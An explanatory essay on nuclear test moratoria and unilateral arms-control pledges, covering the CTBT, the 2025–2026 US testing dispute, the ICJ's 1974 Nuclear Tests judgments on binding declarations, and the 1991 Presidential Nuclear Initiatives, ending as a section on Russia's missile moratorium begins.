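In July 1985, four months after becoming Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that his country would stop all nuclear tests from August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. President Ronald Reagan declined and invited Soviet observers to a test in Nevada.

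Gorbachev extended the halt several times while the Americans kept testing. In April 1986 his government declared that another American test had released it from the pledge, but he renewed the pledge a month later. That December he said that the Soviet Union would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on February 3, and the Soviet Union followed on February 26, after almost 19 months without a test.

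The Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had hurried through its tests before stopping, and that a halt could not be verified. Distrust over verification was already holding up the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. An article on the Joint Verification Experiments in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes the treaty as stuck in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. Gorbachev weakened the verification objection in 1986 by letting American scientists, working with a private environmental group, set up seismographs near the main Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

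But the administration also held that the United States had to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, an objection that seismic monitoring could not resolve. U.S. laboratories were developing warheads for new missiles and a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Washington had prisoner's dilemma preferences, so Soviet restraint gave it no reason to stop.

The halt had more effect on Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for most American tests for a year, provided the Soviet Union also refrained from testing. House leaders dropped the measure that October to avoid undercutting Reagan before his summit with Gorbachev in Reykjavik.

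### Moscow, Washington and Paris, 1991–1996

By 1991 the Soviet government was losing its ability to test. A protest movement in Kazakhstan had pushed it to cancel most of the explosions planned at Semipalatinsk for 1989, and in August 1991 the Kazakh leader, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site. On October 5 Gorbachev, whose country had not tested for almost a year, announced a one-year halt and called on the United States to join. Boris Yeltsin continued the halt in Russia after the Soviet Union dissolved, and in April 1992 President François Mitterrand suspended French tests.

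President George H. W. Bush wanted to keep testing. But Congress attached a halt to a spending bill that also paid for a particle accelerator in Texas, and he signed it in early October 1992. The law stopped all tests for nine months, then permitted up to 15 more, mainly to check safety and reliability. It banned testing after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date.

The law stopped a joint American–British test called Icecap, which engineers at the Nevada site had almost finished preparing (Kimball, 2026, *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right*). The Icecap tower is still standing at the site. Britain did all its testing in Nevada by then, so the vote in Congress halted the British program as well. Few other pledges offer such direct evidence of constraint, and in this case the constraint came from a statute that the president had opposed.

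President Bill Clinton never used the 15 permitted tests. In July 1993 he extended the halt on American testing on the understanding that other countries would also refrain. China, which had made no such promise, tested that October. Clinton ordered preparations for a possible American test but did not conduct one, and in 1995 he extended the halt again, to last until a test ban treaty took effect.

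France, by contrast, resumed testing in 1995, although Mitterrand had predicted that no successor would dare to. Jacques Chirac, elected president that May, announced a final series of up to eight tests in June. His military wanted to validate a new warhead and gather data for computer simulations. Protesters rioted in Tahiti, consumers boycotted French wine, and Australia and New Zealand recalled their ambassadors. France stopped after six tests, in January 1996.

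When France resumed testing in 1995, the other states that had halted their tests did not follow. Chirac had announced an end date and promised to sign a comprehensive ban, so those states could treat the new tests as a delay to a permanent halt. Khrushchev had offered no such limit when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

The negotiators also had a deadline. In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, made that treaty permanent. The deal included a promise to complete a test ban by 1996, according to *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026). China tested until July 29, 1996, and then declared its own moratorium. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) that September.

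Better detection made the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty easier to agree on than the test ban that negotiators failed to reach in 1958. The treaty's monitoring network has more than 300 stations and, as Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note, has detected all six North Korean tests. It can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, a tenth of the size the Geneva experts had aimed for.

The militaries also had less need to test. The Pentagon had wanted a treaty that would permit explosions of up to 500 tons, and when Clinton chose a complete ban in 1995, he promised the weapons laboratories generous funding for computer simulation and for subcritical experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) reports that the secretaries of energy and defense have certified every year since 1996 that the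 arsenal does not need explosive tests. This reduced need helps explain why the halt has lasted, but it also makes three decades of American restraint weaker evidence of a binding pledge than the cancellation of Icecap is.

### A treaty that is not in force

The CTBT takes effect only when all 44 states listed in its annex have ratified it, and nine have not. The United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but have no ratification in effect, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. By September 2026 the treaty had 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting present (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Opponents argued that it would make the US arsenal harder to modernize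 and that other countries would cheat.

Until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) enters into force, restraint depends largely on national moratoria. International law also bars a state that has signed a treaty from defeating its purpose before ratifying, and the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* holds that this binds all signatories. But a state can end that duty by making clear that it doesn't intend to ratify. The 1992 US ban on testing lapsed when India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which met its condition for ending. Later presidents kept the halt as policy.

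Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000. In November 2023 President Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing the ratification, a step Russian officials described as restoring parity with the United States. Russia remains a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did. The withdrawal removed a legal commitment but did not end the halt in testing, which became conditional on American conduct.

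### The dispute since October 2025

In late October 2025, shortly after Putin announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, President Donald Trump wrote that he had instructed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways short of an explosion. Within days the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the order did not cover nuclear explosions. But Trump said in a television interview, quoted in TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, that Russia and China were testing and "we're gonna test also."

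Putin told his military to develop options for resuming tests, while his spokesman said that Russia would keep its moratorium unless the United States tested. China reaffirmed its own moratorium. That autumn, a General Assembly resolution supporting the CTBT passed with 168 votes in favor, 3 abstentions and only the United States against.

In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that "equal basis" referred to Russian and Chinese tests that violated their moratoria. He accused China of conducting a nuclear explosion on June 22, 2020, of hiding it by decoupling, and of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons (Conference on Disarmament, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). Eleven days later, his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that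 the United States would return to testing, though not in the atmosphere, and that Trump would decide when (AFP, *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges*, 2026).

The seismic evidence doesn't settle the accusation. Yeaw cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded at a station in Kazakhstan and called it a probable explosion. The organization that runs the treaty's monitoring network found two events 12 seconds apart, both far below the size at which it can identify a cause. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR detected one small signal whose waves could fit either an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could neither confirm nor refute a test (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

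Decoupling, or muffling an explosion by setting it off in a cavity, makes the event harder to interpret. American officials put its size at about 10 tons, according to Kimball. Liang cites a 2012 National Academies study estimating that a cavity in rock like that at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, would reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. If 10 tons is the apparent yield of a muffled bomb, the actual yield would have been 200 to 400 tons, which the study said was enough to help improve some weapon designs. But the study also found that uncertainty about the amount of muffling would make such a test technically difficult. China called the charge a pretext for American testing. Newsday reported Yeaw's complaint that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada.

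In its annual compliance reports, the State Department has accused Russia of supercritical experiments, which start a self-sustaining chain reaction, at yields too low for distant sensors to detect reliably. Russia denies this. Each moratorium is a national promise with no inspections, so governments have no agreed way to check such a charge, and a government that believes the charge can treat its rival's pledge as broken. If the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty were in force, inspectors could visit a suspect site, although they might find little several years after an experiment.

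The table shows where the nine nuclear-armed states stood by late 2026.

| State | Last confirmed test | CTBT | Position since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1992 | Signed, not ratified | Says it will test on an "equal basis"; no known explosive test |
| Russia | 1990 (Soviet) | Signed; withdrew ratification in 2023 | Will test if the United States does |
| China | 1996 | Signed, not ratified | Reaffirms its moratorium and denies testing |
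| France | 1996 | Ratified | Keeps its moratorium; voted for the 2025 resolution |
| United Kingdom | 1991 | Ratified | Keeps its moratorium; voted for the 2025 resolution |
| India | 1998 | Not signed | Keeps its moratorium; abstained on the resolution |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Not signed | Keeps its moratorium; voted for the resolution |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Signed, not ratified | Voted for the resolution |
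| North Korea | 2017 | Not signed | Did not vote; in 2020 disowned a moratorium it had announced in 2018 |

Trump's instruction has not led to any known nuclear explosion, but that is weak evidence that the moratorium is holding him back. American planners have long estimated that a fully instrumented underground test would take two to three years to prepare. Kimball reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, planned in an internal document from February 2026 to carry out the directive before the end of 2028. The document is unclear about whether that means an explosion.

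The United States has strong military reasons not to resume testing. It has data from more than a thousand explosions and China from 45, so a general return to testing would probably teach China more. Rusten makes this argument but still thinks China very unlikely to test first if the United States and Russia hold back. The American halt may therefore survive because it suits the United States, as it did for most of the past thirty years. The arguments for testing include the belief in Washington that its rivals are already cheating. In 2020, Trump's officials also discussed using a test to gain leverage in arms control talks.

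Other governments expect that one test would lead to more. In February 2026 Russia's ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, warned of a "domino effect," according to a report carried by Space War. An NPT review conference in May might have urged all the nuclear powers to keep their moratoria, but it ended without an agreed document, chiefly because of a dispute over Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that in August the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that even contemplating a resumption was dangerous. Russian officials blame Washington for the test ban treaty's failure to take effect, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). Moskva 24's *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных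 испытаний в мире* (2026) reports that in mid-November the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said that tests might resume somewhere in the world and that Russia would then respond.

Some efforts in the autumn of 2026 addressed the detection problem. The United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognize a decoupled nuclear test, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026). *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that Washington and Beijing were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites in October. If those visits included the test sites, inspectors could bring neutron detectors, which Rusten says could probably show whether an experiment had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. Jill Hruby, a former head of the National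 Nuclear Security Administration, similarly proposed in 2023 that American, Russian and Chinese observers take radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments.

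## The French test pledge of 1974 and when a declaration becomes law

Governments usually treat a halt to nuclear testing as a policy they can change when their needs change. In 1974 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, decided that one such announcement, by France, was legally binding. Its judgments on French testing in the Pacific are still the chief authority for the idea that a state can bind itself by a public statement alone.

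### Two lawsuits over fallout

France began testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over Polynesia in 1966. It had not joined the 1963 treaty against such tests, so Australia and New Zealand could not accuse it of breaking that treaty and instead sued under general international law on May 9, 1973. The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974) records that Australia wanted the judges to declare further atmospheric tests in the South Pacific unlawful and to order France to stop. New Zealand asked for a declaration that the tests violated its rights. France replied that the court plainly had no jurisdiction and sent nobody to the hearings. In June 1973 the court ordered France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries while the cases continued, but France still tested in the summers of 1973 and 1974.

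By then French engineers were almost ready to test underground. On June 8, 1974, the office of the new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, announced that France would be able to do so after that summer's series. Two days later the French embassy in Wellington told New Zealand that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events." New Zealand's prime minister replied that this was not an unqualified renunciation.

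On July 25, Giscard told a press conference he had made it clear that "this round of atmospheric tests would be the last." On October 11, his defense minister said that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone remarked that the minister had not added "in the normal course of events," he agreed.

On December 20, 1974, the International Court of Justice (1974) held by nine votes to six that these and similar statements obliged France to hold no more atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. The majority thought this gave Australia and New Zealand what they had really wanted, so no dispute remained. The court therefore never decided whether atmospheric testing was illegal.

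### The court's reasoning

The judges held that a declaration creates a legal obligation if the state making it intends to bind itself, and that a court has to infer this intention from the words and the circumstances. States make many official statements without this intention, and the judges said that courts should read a statement narrowly if it would limit a state's freedom of action.

The state must also make the undertaking publicly, but its form hardly matters. A remark at a press conference can create an obligation, just as a signed document can. France had addressed the whole world, and the court did not require a specific promise to Australia or New Zealand.

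The speaker must have authority to commit the state. A president's public statements are acts of the state, and Giscard's ministers had spoken under his authority, so the judges read all the statements together. This helped them deal with the embassy's qualification, which the president and the defense minister had later left out.

The obligation rests on good faith, the same principle that makes treaties binding. Other states may trust such a declaration and insist that the state that made it respect it. The declaration binds even if they don't accept it, reply to it or offer anything in return. Australia and New Zealand had told the court that the French statements fell short of a commitment, but the judges said they would interpret the statements for themselves.

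In the parallel New Zealand judgment, the International Court of Justice (1974) added that France had not reserved an "arbitrary power of reconsideration." France had always denied that any existing rule prohibited its tests, but this made no difference because the new obligation came from the promise itself.

The French case had a partial precedent. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 the court's predecessor held Norway to this. But Denmark had offered not to oppose Norway's claim to Spitsbergen. In *Word Made Law*, Franck (1975) pointed out that the court went further in the French case, because it found an obligation without any exchange of promises. He welcomed this, arguing that nuclear-armed states need to be able to rely on each other's word to avoid miscalculation.

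### Whether France meant to bind itself

The weakest step in the judgment is its finding that France intended to bind itself. De Castro (1974), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge de Castro*, accepted that the French statements were clear and repeated, and that France seriously meant to stop. But a government can announce plans, or even make a morally binding promise, without creating a legal duty. De Castro saw no sign that France had wished to give up atmospheric tests forever, even if its defense required them again. He thought the French government regarded its statements as political, and he doubted that international law generally enforced a promise that nobody had accepted.

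Four other dissenters objected to how the court had handled the cases. In their *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues (1974) noted that the court had told the parties to argue only about jurisdiction and whether it could hear the claims. It then decided the cases on the legal effect of the French statements without asking either side about it or notifying France that the judges were considering whether it had bound itself. The dissenters also thought that a promise pieced together from somewhat different statements gave New Zealand less security than a ruling on whether the tests were legal.

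Rubin (1977), in *The International Legal Effects of Unilateral Declarations*, found that only six of the fifteen judges had endorsed the key paragraphs on unilateral declarations. He also noted that in 1957, when Egypt made a declaration about the Suez Canal, the French delegate told the UN Security Council that a state could amend or annul its own unilateral declaration unilaterally. Given that position, it is hard to believe that France expected statements at a press conference to bind it permanently.

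McWhinney (1977), in a letter to the *American Journal of International Law*, defended the ruling as pragmatic, arguing that it repaired the political damage from the 1973 interim order, which France had ignored. He quoted a judge in the majority who feared that continuing the case would make states flee the court's jurisdiction. That is a fair defense of ending the case, but it also suggests the judges had a reason to find a promise whether or not France had made one.

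Franck proposed asking what interested listeners could reasonably have assumed instead of what the speaker privately meant. Judges would then not have to guess at a government's state of mind. But the two governments with the most at stake had both said they heard no firm commitment. Franck recognized that they may have said so partly to keep their lawsuits going, though the words "in the normal course of events" gave them good reason for doubt.

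France never tested in the atmosphere again. But it had already learned to test underground, so its compliance is weak evidence that the legal obligation constrained it. China, the only other country still testing in the atmosphere, did not follow France and continued until 1980.

### New Zealand's second attempt

The 1974 judgments allowed Australia and New Zealand to return to court if "the basis of this Judgment were to be affected." This mattered because the two countries had no obvious way to bring a new case. France had withdrawn its general consent to the court's jurisdiction in January 1974, while the original cases were pending.

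In May 1995 France agreed to exercise "utmost restraint" in testing, according to The Lawyer's *Nuclear Testing. Timetable of Events*. The phrase set no limit that a court could have applied. A month later President Jacques Chirac announced a new series of underground tests. On August 21 New Zealand asked the court to reopen its case, arguing that its complaint had always been about radioactive contamination and that underground explosions might release radioactive material into the sea.

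The court rejected the request on September 22 by twelve votes to three. Its 1974 judgment had rested on a French promise about atmospheric tests, so only a return to atmospheric testing could affect its basis. By then France had carried out the first of the new tests. The dissenters of 1974 had been right that a ruling built on a promise was weak. A finding that France had no right to contaminate its neighbors might have given New Zealand grounds to challenge underground tests as well.

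### How later cases narrowed the rule

In 1986 a chamber of the court decided a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali. Mali's president had told an interviewer in 1975 that his country would obey an African mediation commission even if it drew the frontier through Mali's capital. The chamber held that this remark did not bind Mali. It reasoned that France could hardly have reassured the whole world in 1974 except by a unilateral declaration, but Mali and Burkina Faso could have signed an ordinary agreement if they had wanted a legal commitment. When a treaty is available, a state's choice of a looser form suggests that it did not mean to bind itself.

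The International Law Commission worked on unilateral acts for about a decade. One view in its debates was that these acts were too varied to codify and that guidelines would serve states better. The work led to the Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006), which mostly restate the 1974 reasoning. Papa (2022) reports that most scholars do not find the principles fully convincing.

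However, the principles give more weight to the reactions of other states. The commission gives the example of statements that the five permanent members of the Security Council made in April 1995 about the security of countries without nuclear weapons. Those countries doubted that the statements were binding, and the commission says in its commentary that the content of the statements justified their skepticism.

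The principles also explain what the court meant by arbitrary reconsideration. Whether a state has withdrawn a binding declaration arbitrarily depends partly on what the declaration says about revocation, how far other states have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally. A state can therefore sometimes withdraw a legally binding pledge, though less easily than it can drop a policy.

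The most useful recent case for judging modern pledges is a dispute over access to the sea. Bolivia, which lost its coast to Chile in a nineteenth-century war, argued that decades of Chilean statements had created a duty to negotiate Bolivian access. In *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018), the International Court of Justice examined the statements one by one and found no such duty, because Chile had said it was willing to negotiate but had not promised to. The two presidents signed a joint declaration in 1975, but the judges considered its language political. In 1986 the two foreign ministers issued separate communiqués on the same day, in different words, and these did not create an obligation either.

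Bolivia also argued that these acts together bound Chile even if none did so alone, but the International Court of Justice (2018) rejected this too. In 1974 the judges had read the French statements as a whole, and the commission accepts in its commentary that a series of statements can create an obligation that no single one would. After the Bolivian case, however, a government would be unwise to rely on repetition alone to make political statements legally binding.

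### Whether the present pledges are binding

The American promise of April 2022 on anti-satellite tests has the strongest claim to be law of any recent pledge. In the published text, the United States "commits not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing." This is firmer than anything Giscard said, and it names one act, with no condition or end date. Vice President Harris announced the pledge publicly, and several dozen governments matched it, so they could argue that they had relied on it. Harris needed authorization to bind the country, and the White House's publication of the pledge as a national commitment is good evidence that she had it.

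The best counterargument is that Washington did not intend a legal obligation. It had long been wary of legal limits on anti-satellite weapons, and it chose not to propose a treaty. It presented the pledge as a way to establish a new international "norm," a word governments often use for standards that are not law. Rubin also notes that the United States had earlier rejected the idea that Austria's declaration of neutrality had legal force of its own. A court that followed only the 1974 judgments could well find the United States bound, but the later cases make that less likely.

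Even if the pledge is binding, the United States might be able to withdraw it lawfully. The text does not mention revocation. States that responded with their own pledges could object that they had relied on the American one, though most of them had no such weapon to give up. If Russia or China resumed destructive tests, the United States could argue that circumstances had changed fundamentally.

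The human-control statements of 2022 are weaker. In a paper for that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France said they "will maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The American *Nuclear Posture Review*, a Pentagon policy document published that October, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for such actions. A lawyer arguing that the joint paper is binding would stress the word "will" and the formal setting, where three nuclear powers were addressing countries that had given up nuclear weapons partly in return for restraint.

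But the three governments introduced their promise as consistent with "long-standing policy," and governments are free to revise policy. The promise is probably also too vague to be law, because they did not define "critical" or "involvement." If a court read those words narrowly, as it should in case of doubt, the obligation might require little more than having some person take part at each important stage.

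The 2024 readouts from Lima raise no question of authority, since Presidents Biden and Xi could commit their countries without special authorization. According to the American text, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," and the Chinese text is nearly the same. This similarity sets the readouts apart from the communiqués in the Bolivian case, in which the court also repeated its earlier view that a joint communiqué can be an international agreement.

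The wording of the Lima statement makes the argument that it is not binding much the stronger one. In 1977 the Bolivian and Chilean foreign ministers reaffirmed "the need of continuing with the negotiations," and the court found no obligation in that phrase. The Lima statement also affirms a need, which expresses a shared opinion, and neither readout says what the United States or China will do.

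No court is likely to settle whether these pledges are binding, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have consented. The United States ended its general consent in the 1980s, France has not renewed the consent it withdrew in 1974, and neither Russia nor the People's Republic of China has ever given general consent. Britain has, but it excludes most disputes about nuclear weapons. If one of these pledges is binding, the main effect will probably be inside governments, where a legal adviser could tell a minister that breaking it would be unlawful.

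### Pledges and customary law

A unilateral declaration can bind only the state that makes it, so France could acquire an obligation in 1974 while China remained free to test. A customary rule can bind states that never promised anything, but unlike a binding declaration, it needs a general practice among states and a belief that the law requires that practice.

Restraint is poor evidence of customary law unless states refrain because they think the law requires it, a point the court's predecessor made in a 1927 case about a collision at sea. Most countries can't destroy a satellite, so the fact that they never have doesn't show what they believe the law to be. Even a pledge is ambiguous evidence, since a state that volunteers to stop testing implies that it was free to continue. The practice of the states most affected by a rule also counts heavily. For anti-satellite tests these include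 Russia and China, which voted against the 2022 UN resolution calling for pledges.

One unilateral declaration did grow into a general rule. In 1945 President Harry Truman claimed the resources of the seabed next to the American coast. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, other states responded with similar claims, and by 1958 the idea was in a treaty. The court later described Truman's proclamation as the starting point of the law on the subject. But Truman was claiming something that other coastal states also wanted. States have much less reason to copy a pledge to restrain a capability they share, because they would have to give something up.

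## American and Russian nuclear pledges without a treaty, 1991 to 2026

In the autumn of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union copied each other's restraint on a large scale. On September 27, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy or withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range arms for battlefields and naval combat. Mikhail Gorbachev responded on October 5 with similar promises and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. On January 28, 1992, Bush announced further cuts, mostly to long-range forces. The next day Boris Yeltsin, president of newly independent Russia, reaffirmed and expanded Gorbachev's promises.

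These reciprocal pledges became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. Corin estimates in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that they took perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons out of service, the deepest nuclear reductions until then.

### What each side promised

The table combines both rounds. Most of the stockpile estimates come from Joshua Handler, a Princeton researcher whom Corin cites. The lowest Soviet figure comes from the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*.

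| | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and other short-range ground weapons | Bring home and destroy all of them | Destroy all artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles |
| Air-defense warheads | No pledge | Move to central storage; destroy half |
| Naval weapons | Remove from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft in "normal circumstances"; destroy some and store the rest | Remove from surface ships, multipurpose submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy a third |
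| Other air-delivered bombs | No pledge | Destroy half; store the rest if the United States reciprocates |
| Alert levels | Stand down strategic bombers and the missiles due to retire under the START treaty | Stand down strategic bombers and 503 intercontinental missiles |
| Tactical weapons in 1991 | About 7,200 | 12,000 to 21,700 |
| Tactical weapons in 2001 | About 1,700 | About 3,600 |
| Implied reduction | About 5,500 | About 8,400 to 18,100 |

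The United States and Russia together cut between 14,000 and 24,000 weapons, so the usual figure of 17,000 is toward the low end. The uncertainty about the size of the Soviet stockpile in 1991 was larger than the entire American stockpile. Some of the reduction came from retirements unrelated to the pledges.

American figures are also inconsistent. The United States said it would eliminate all 850 of its warheads for the short-range Lance missile, but declassified documents show that it had dismantled 1,170 such warheads by 1997.

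The promises made it difficult to account for the weapons. Yeltsin promised to destroy half or a third of stockpiles whose size he did not disclose, and neither side accepted a ceiling on what it could keep. Russia could therefore keep its promises and still end up with far more tactical weapons than the United States.

### Speed before inspection

In August 1991, hard-line officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev. During the attempt, American intelligence noticed what it called "anomalies" in the Soviet missile forces, and Washington was unsure who controlled the nuclear arsenal. Several Soviet republics were also moving toward independence with nuclear weapons on their soil. Tactical weapons seemed especially easy to steal or seize because they were small and scattered among many units. In early September, Bush told his advisers to draft new proposals, and he announced the result three weeks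 later.

A treaty could not have taken effect that quickly. START, which limited long-range weapons, took nine years to negotiate and came into force only at the end of 1994. The Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after Gorbachev's reply. On December 21, 1991, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to send all their tactical weapons to Russia by July 1992, and they met the deadline.

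The danger was probably smaller than it looked from Washington. Corin notes that the Soviet military shared the concern and by early 1991 had withdrawn its tactical weapons from every republic except Russia and those three. Still, Bush's announcement let Gorbachev withdraw the rest without appearing to disarm alone.

Inspection would have caused delay and been unusually intrusive. START inspectors mostly counted large objects such as missiles and bombers. A truck can carry many nuclear artillery shells, so inspectors would have had to enter warhead storage sites and dismantling plants, where they might have learned about weapon designs and weaknesses in security. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between openness and security.

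Gorbachev's side proposed talks on a binding, verifiable treaty covering tactical weapons, but the United States did not accept. Bush thought the most urgent task was to get Soviet warheads into guarded depots, and he preferred an imperfect withdrawal in 1991 to a verified one several years later.

### Weapons already on the way out

The two militaries might have made these cuts without the pledges. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian legislator and arms control specialist, said in 1999 that the Soviet weapons covered by the pledges would have become obsolete and been dismantled in any case. The United States had also retired several tactical systems before Bush announced its pledges, including nuclear demolition charges and ground-launched cruise missiles.

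The American planning record only partly supports this. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had commissioned a study that recommended scrapping nuclear artillery. The shells were expensive and prone to trouble, and accurate conventional weapons could do much of the same work. But the Pentagon's policy staff under Paul Wolfowitz strongly opposed the recommendation. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, had sought since the mid-1980s to remove nuclear cruise missiles from ships, without success. Bush's package went further than either Powell's study or Scowcroft's idea.

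The coup therefore seems to have settled an argument inside the American government in favor of officials who already thought the weapons were of little use. That makes the American pledge a modest sacrifice, and so a fairly weak signal of American intentions. The pledge still changed American deployments. By July 1992 the United States had removed all its nuclear weapons from South Korea, and in Europe it kept only air-delivered bombs.

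The effect on Soviet policy is harder to establish. In his remark, Arbatov addressed whether the weapons would have disappeared but said little about when. Because the Soviet state was collapsing, moving warheads into secure storage a few years earlier or later could have mattered a great deal.

### Charges that nobody could settle

The United States finished its withdrawals in 1992 and its dismantling in 2003. At the 2000 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia reported that it had "fully and consistently implemented" its own initiatives. At the 2005 conference, it said that all its tactical weapons were in central storage on Russian territory.

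In October 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a US assistant secretary of state, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not kept all its commitments. The Russian Foreign Ministry replied that the measures were goodwill gestures and that it was wrong to call them obligations. In June 2005 the State Department complained that Russia had not said publicly what had become of its nuclear artillery shells, mines, air-defense warheads and naval aircraft weapons. The department did not claim to know that Russia had kept them.

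The most detailed Russian account came in 2007 from Colonel General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, who was in charge of the military's nuclear warheads. He said that Russia had cut its tactical nuclear weapons by 50 percent in the air force, 60 percent in missile defense troops and 30 percent on the navy's nuclear submarines. Yeltsin had promised cuts of a half, a half and a third, respectively. If the categories correspond, Russia had met the first two targets and narrowly missed the naval one. The ground forces were supposed to give up all their tactical nuclear weapons. Verkhovtsev said that Russia had committed itself to removing them completely, but did not explicitly say that it had finished.

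Outsiders had no way to check these percentages, because Russia never published the starting numbers. About twenty years after the pledges, Kristensen's *Non Strategic Nuclear Weapons* still urged Russia to finish eliminating its ground-launched weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that the State Department's 2017 compliance report did not repeat the department's earlier complaints, though the department had not announced that Russia had resolved them.

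The two governments drew different lessons about unwritten arms control. When they agreed in 2002 to reduce their long-range weapons, the George W. Bush administration wanted to use parallel announcements, as in 1991. According to Corin, Russia insisted on a treaty, and the United States gave way. The treaty was very short and had no verification rules of its own.

### The return of short-range and naval weapons

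In 2010 President Barack Obama's administration retired the navy's last nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles, which had been in storage since the withdrawal from ships. In 2018 President Donald Trump's first administration proposed a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy. President Joe Biden tried to cancel it, but Congress kept funding it and ordered the navy to have it ready by 2034. The navy intends to put it on attack submarines. Bush had reserved the right to return nuclear weapons to those submarines in a crisis, but carrying the new missile on routine peacetime patrols would end his pledge to keep them off.

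Russia has fielded the Iskander, a short-range ground-launched missile system, and the Kalibr, a naval cruise missile, both of which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Gorbachev promised in 1991 to destroy all warheads for tactical missiles, so a nuclear-armed Iskander is hard to reconcile with his pledge. Because the same launchers are used for both nuclear and conventional missiles, satellite images can't show which warheads Russia has assigned to them.

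According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, Russia has also moved tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus since 2023. In 2005 Russia had said that all such weapons were inside its own borders. But neither Gorbachev nor Yeltsin had promised to keep them there permanently, just as Bush had not promised to remove American bombs from Europe.

The reductions have lasted much better than confidence in the pledges has. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* puts the American stockpile at about 230 tactical weapons, including around 100 in Europe, and the Russian one at 1,000 to 2,000. Both are a small fraction of their 1991 levels. Expense and obsolescence probably explain much of why the reductions have lasted, since neither army would gain much from rebuilding thousands of nuclear artillery shells.

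### Russia's missile moratorium, 2019–2025

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, including those with conventional warheads. In August 2019 the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile called the 9M729. Russia said the missile's range was short enough to be legal.

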